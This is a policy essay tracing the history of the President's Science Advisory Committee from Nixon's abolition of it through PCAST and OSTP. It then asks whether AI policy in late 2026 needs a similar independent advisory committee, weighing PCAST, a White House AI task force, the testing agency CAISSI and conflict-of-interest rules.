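DuBridge resigned in August 1970. According to *DuBridge's Exit*, his friends told Time that he was dismayed by attacks from other scientists, who blamed him for cuts in research money. He later said that the White House staff had built "an impenetrable wall around the President", a remark quoted in HuffPost's *When A President Banishes Science From The White House*. David, who came from Bell Laboratories, left in January 1973 for a job in industry.

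PSAC's members offered their resignations after Nixon won re-election in November 1972, as presidential appointees customarily do. Nixon accepted them and appointed no replacements. No statute had created the committee, so he did not need Congress's permission to let it lapse.

OST did have a legal basis. Early in 1973 Nixon sent Congress a plan to abolish it, the U.S. government's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), which would transfer "all functions vested by law" in OST to the director of NSF. The director, Guyford Stever, also became science adviser. He now had to evaluate agencies of the same rank as his own, an arrangement Kennedy had abandoned as unworkable in 1962. He also had his own agency's research budget to protect.

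### Three explanations

Garwin thinks the conflict over missile defence probably contributed to Nixon's decision, and that White House staff also resented his SST testimony. He says PSAC members asked DuBridge whether they should resign before testifying on missile defence. DuBridge asked the president and reported that they should stay, because Congress needed their personal views. In Primack and von Hippel's less generous account, the administration asked members opposed to Safeguard to keep quiet and offered the Senate a member who supported a limited version. Whichever account is right, Kissinger's note shows hostility. But the note was three years old by 1973, and Congress and the arms control treaty had largely settled the disputes over missile defence and the SST. David also says that the White House staff, not Nixon, had been unhappy with DuBridge.

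Nixon was also cutting the White House staff as a whole. His plan covered the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council as well as OST, as the title of a report by the House Committee on Government Operations (1973) shows. These broader cuts help to explain the timing, but they are less convincing as the whole explanation, because Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, remembers a White House determined to get rid of its "entire science apparatus".

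Perhaps the committee had instead stopped being useful to the president, though the White House could still find a use for it when the advice suited. Burr considers it marginal by 1970, and government departments now had their own chief scientists. But Kissinger had asked PSAC for a panel on chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon then renounced biological weapons altogether, which went further than the panel expected. Garwin admits that the panel was a small part of that decision.

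The three explanations probably work best together. Nixon left PSAC out of the Safeguard decision before Panofsky, Goldberger and Drell testified to the Senate, so he was not at first punishing the committee for their testimony. The public disputes then made his staff more hostile to it. When he decided to shrink the White House, nobody with influence there had much reason to save the committee.

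### The dilemma of confidential advice

Advisers have good reasons to keep quiet. Presidents will not share secrets or half-formed plans with people who may repeat them to Congress. An adviser who speaks out may also lose the chance to prevent a worse mistake later, and a more obliging person may take the job. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who agreed with most of Bazelon's opinion, added that officials need frank private advice and that the president, not his advisers, is accountable to the public for the decision.

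However, advisers' silence can mislead the public. McNamara, Packard and Foster all cited scientists in support of decisions that those scientists opposed, and the public could find out only because some of the scientists objected. Mervis explains in *Mr. President, What About...?* that advisers have to keep their advice confidential for it to be useful, but their authority comes from public trust in their expertise. If advisers never correct the record, officials can use that trust to justify decisions they have already made.

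Primack and von Hippel argue that advisers owe their first loyalty to the public, and should speak out when a policy threatens public health or when officials suppress or misrepresent the facts. They suspect that people who stay silent to preserve their influence usually overestimate how much they will have later. They seem right about that, but their rule leaves each adviser to judge when the threat is serious enough, and a president who expects advisers to follow it will probably tell them less. Garwin stayed on the committee, testified when invited and left the release of the report to the courts. It is hard to see how he could have been more careful, but the White House staff apparently resented his testimony anyway. Bazelon's distinction between facts and recommendations would at least have let Congress see the evidence on the SST while Nixon kept his advisers' opinions private.

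### What came after

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in October 1972, a few months before PSAC ended. *Toward an Open Advisory System* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) calls it a limited but important step. The Act requires committees that advise the government to have a fair balance of viewpoints and to be free of inappropriate influence from whoever appoints them. They must announce meetings at least 15 days ahead and hold them in public, unless the president or an agency head has grounds to close them, such as national security. The law still has some force. In 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *A String of Erratic Decisions*, a federal judge ruled that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had violated the law on advisory boards by firing an entire vaccine committee.

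Nixon's arrangement for science advice lasted three years. In an August 1974 letter to President Gerald Ford's counsel, the National Academy of Sciences said that most knowledgeable people considered the arrangement insufficient (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974). Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in May 1976 through the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*, which also repealed the transfer to NSF. The Senate confirms OSTP's director, whom congressional committees can question. The statute therefore protects the office's existence and Congress's access to its director, but it cannot make a president listen to the office's advice.

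The outside committee did not get the same protection. President George H. W. Bush created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in 1990. It needs renewal every two years, and its members serve at the president's pleasure. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a Rice University study based on official records and interviews with 19 former members, describes how much this dependence on the president matters. Barack Obama often attended PCAST's meetings, while Donald Trump never met with the council in his first term and appointed its members more than two years into it. PCAST's budget averaged about $600,000 a year before 2012, compared with more than $10 million for PSAC after adjusting for inflation.

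PCAST has also faced the conflict between openness and candour. It met privately under Bush until publishers sued in 1992 and forced the release of its papers. Over the next 16 years it held only one closed full meeting. Obama brought back private sessions, and the law lets PCAST's working groups, which do much of the drafting, meet without the public.

The study concludes that PCAST has a substantive role, giving the White House policy advice, and a symbolic one, showing that the president takes science seriously. The balance has shifted with each president's interest and the council's resources. The study is somewhat generous in counting well-developed recommendations as evidence of the substantive role even if nobody acts on them. But some did change policy. A PCAST report under Obama led the Food and Drug Administration to let people buy hearing aids over the counter.

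## Does AI need a similar committee?

Hardly anyone appears to have proposed reviving PSAC for AI. Writers on AI policy often mention Sputnik, but usually to argue for more spending or a faster race with China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, 2021) recalled that Congress had invested heavily in the National Science Foundation after Sputnik, and recommended a sister agency for technology. The leaders of Stanford HAI (2023), a university AI institute, urged President Joe Biden to invest in AI as the government had in NASA. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) likens a Chinese AI model to Sputnik and discusses how Trump can win the race.

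Other writers draw on different institutions and episodes from the 1940s and 1950s. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an independent research institution like RAND, which worked on nuclear strategy. *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), a newsletter from the technology policy group SCSP, draws on Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president on American science. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations to argue for clear federal rules.

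The clearest calls to bring back something like PSAC were not about AI. Scientific American's *On Science Advice to the President* (1989) described the post-Sputnik arrangement as the best the White House had ever had and called for its return. Wang wrote in 2007 that the country still needed PSAC's technological skepticism, but he was thinking of Iraq. More recently, in *Public, Media, and AI*, Wang recalled that a copy of his book on PSAC had reached John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and that a friend later told him Holdren was reading it.

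The case for an AI version of PSAC therefore has to rest on PSAC's history and on arguments made for other bodies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. That warning matters less for a comparison of advisory committees, because a president may need independent technical advice about AI whether or not AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

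### What the president has in late 2026

President Trump re-established PCAST, the outside advisory council, in January 2025. It can have up to 24 members, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Its co-chairs are the president's assistant for science and technology and the White House "AI and crypto czar", a post first held by the venture capitalist David Sacks.

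Trump named the first 13 members of his science advisory council on 25 March 2026. They include Larry Ellison of Oracle, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Only one is an academic scientist, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, which reproduces a report from the journal *Science*. Most of the others come from technology companies. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), a web page dated 26 October, still refers to "the first members", so Trump may not have filled the remaining seats.

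On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and new AI czar, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, two cabinet secretaries and Sacks as further members. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. That period began when it adopted a charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so the report is due in mid-February 2027.

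At the same meeting they agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, covering three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can do harm as well as good
- "model control and accountability", which presumably means keeping AI systems under control and deciding who answers for them

PCAST does not seem to have published the report by early December.

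The task force is also following up on a voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

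CAISSI, a small division of the Commerce Department, tests new AI models for the government. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISSI's findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISSI more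 prominence and money.

PSAC also worked out of the White House, but its members had other jobs and could resign without losing their livelihoods. CAISSI's staff cannot resign so easily, and the former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Being close to the president is therefore riskier for CAISSI's independence than it was for PSAC's.

The table compares the three current bodies with PSAC's six design features.

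| PSAC | PCAST | Super Intelligence Force | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time members from outside government | Yes, but mostly from technology companies | No, nearly all are serving officials | No, government staff |
| Specialist panels did the studies | Working groups can do so | Officials run its working groups | Its own staff test models |
| Clearance to see military secrets | Executives know their own companies' secrets, but not their rivals' | The chair oversees the intelligence agencies | Helps to test models before release |
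| Chaired by the president's full-time science adviser | Co-chaired by the president's science assistant and the AI czar | Chaired by the director of national intelligence | No permanent head |
| Reported directly to the president | Yes, on paper | Yes, and the vice president is a member | Reports to the Commerce Department and informally to the White House |
| No programmes of its own to defend | None, but members' companies have a lot at stake | Members run agencies that use or regulate AI | Has its own tests and budget to defend |

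PCAST most resembles PSAC in its formal structure. The main difference is its membership, which a president can change without a new law. Biden's PCAST had two university scientists as co-chairs. At a public meeting in April 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao presented the council's work on how AI could help scientists (PCAST, 2024).

### Four kinds of body

A small independent committee would mainly protect the president from people with something to sell. Eisenhower had no such protection when Teller and Lawrence promised him a clean bomb, and claims about AI are at least as hard for a president to check. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI argued for racing China while their companies won defence contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. They may have been right about China, but a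 president should also hear from advisers with no financial stake in the decision.

Such a committee would also be cheap and quick to set up. The Week's *AI* quotes a related proposal from Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively, for mandatory audits of developers' safety claims "by independent expert bodies overseen by the government". Auditing companies is a different job from advising a president, but both need people with the same independence.

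Defenders of PCAST can reply that its executives learn before outsiders what the next models can do, what they cost to build and which safeguards would slow them down. They also have the president's attention, which PSAC eventually lost. If the council is short of academics, Trump can add some, since he initially filled only 13 of the 24 seats.

Executives would have a conflict of interest, because they would be advising on rules for their own companies. FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026) reports scientists' concern that the council will put technological interests ahead of scientific ones. The risk report would be harder to write impartially, because a frank chapter on model control and accountability might recommend costly obligations for members' own firms. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by US President Dwight D Eisenhower* applies Eisenhower's warning about a "scientific-technological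 elite" to Silicon Valley. If Kistiakowsky was right that Eisenhower meant people tied to the arms industry, the warning fits a council of executives better than a committee of professors.

A permanent technical agency could test AI models itself, which no part-time committee can do. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI released models in 2026 that were much better at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hastily set up a task force in response, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The institute estimates that a plan for federal AI standards, monitoring and testing would cost up to $84 million. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

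Advocates differ on how to build this agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI and giving it secure computers and specialist staff. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory outside the civil service, which could compete with companies for staff. It would have the same legal form as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so it would still have institutional interests. It would also depend on the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies.

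Political interference is a more immediate problem. On 31 March 2026 the America First Policy Institute asked Congress to give CAISSI more money and said it needed protection from political turnover (*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). In April CAISSI got a new director, who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.

The argument for wider public membership starts from a different complaint, that experts should not decide alone what risks everyone else must take. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with early genetic engineering. Biologists had paused some of their own experiments and drafted safety rules, which the federal government turned into guidelines in June 1976. Cambridge's mayor held his own hearing the day the guidelines were announced. That autumn,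 a city review board met in public twice a week and questioned Harvard and MIT scientists about their plans. It asked for regular laboratory inspections and a biohazards committee, which went beyond the federal guidelines. The city council passed an ordinance in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

The biologists' rules were a reasonable start, but the board got more safeguards without driving the research away. However, the board had strong leverage because the city was threatening a complete ban, and a presidential council would not have that leverage.

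In The New Atlantis' *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), M. Anthony Mills proposes a presidential council on AI ethics modelled on President George W. Bush's bioethics council, which included philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. In 2002 the bioethics council's members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split on cloning for medical research, seven in favour and ten against, and they published their reasons. PSAC's recommendation to stop nuclear testing mixed a technical estimate with a political judgement, and it might have been more useful if it had set out members' positions and reasons in the same way. Critics of the bioethics council complained that it had too little technical expertise and too much groupthink. The Council on Competitiveness proposes a bipartisan national commission with both technical and non-technical members, including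 engineers, economists, educators and military strategists.

### Where AI differs from 1957

The government owned most of the secrets PSAC needed, so members with clearance could usually see them. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes that two government programmes, Apollo and the Minuteman missile, used more than 95 percent of all the chips made in 1965. Today private companies pay for AI and employ most of the experts, and a security clearance does not entitle anyone to see an unreleased AI model.

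The president may already have a way to get some of this information. The Defense Production Act lets him survey companies about the country's industrial capacity. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, suggest using it every quarter to ask developers what their best models can do, including models they use only internally. The government could keep the answers confidential, and a committee with clearance could read them much as PSAC read Pentagon files. But the companies would be describing their own products, so a testing agency would still need to check their answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further, calling for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

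Financial interests are a further difference, though the earlier advisers were not free of them. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) reviews a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that Bethe and Garwin held contracts with weapons makers when they published their 1968 article against missile defence. Wilson also says that their first draft supported the weapon and that the magazine's editors helped to reverse its position. This is hard to reconcile with Garwin's description of the article as a summary of their conclusions on PSAC's panels. Still, a consulting contract is a much smaller stake than running the company whose products are under review.

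Conflict-of-interest rules could deal with much of this. The government could bar committee members from holding shares in AI companies or working for them. The committee's panels could still question company researchers without giving them a vote, much as PSAC's panels consulted industry specialists. These rules would exclude many of the best-informed people. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and that academics often depend on companies for computing power. But PSAC had only eighteen members, and there should be enough independent researchers to fill a committee that size, even if there are too few to staff a large agency at government salaries.

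Findings about AI also go out of date within months, as new models replace the ones researchers tested. PSAC had a similar problem when new explosions undermined the 1958 findings on test detection, and the Berkner panel reported within three months. A part-time committee can therefore move fast if it has a standing panel that already knows the subject, as PSAC had on missile defence. The Super Intelligence Force's deadline is about as short, but a single February report will give little information about models that come out in the summer. Standing panels would still need a steady supply of new test results.

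A similar committee would help only if the president wanted its advice. During Trump's first term, PCAST did not meet for more than 33 months (AIP, 2019). For AI, Congress created a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee by law and gave it a mandate to advise the president. The committee drafted a report for the incoming administration (NAIAC, 2025), but its mandate does not ensure that the president will read the report.

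Congress could make an agency useful even under an uninterested president by guaranteeing its budget and requiring it to publish test results, which companies, the public and Congress itself could use. A confidential committee advises only the president, and if it had to publish its advice, it would face the dilemma that Garwin faced over the supersonic airliner. Such a committee also depends much more than an agency does on personal trust, which takes time to build, as it did for Killian and Eisenhower.
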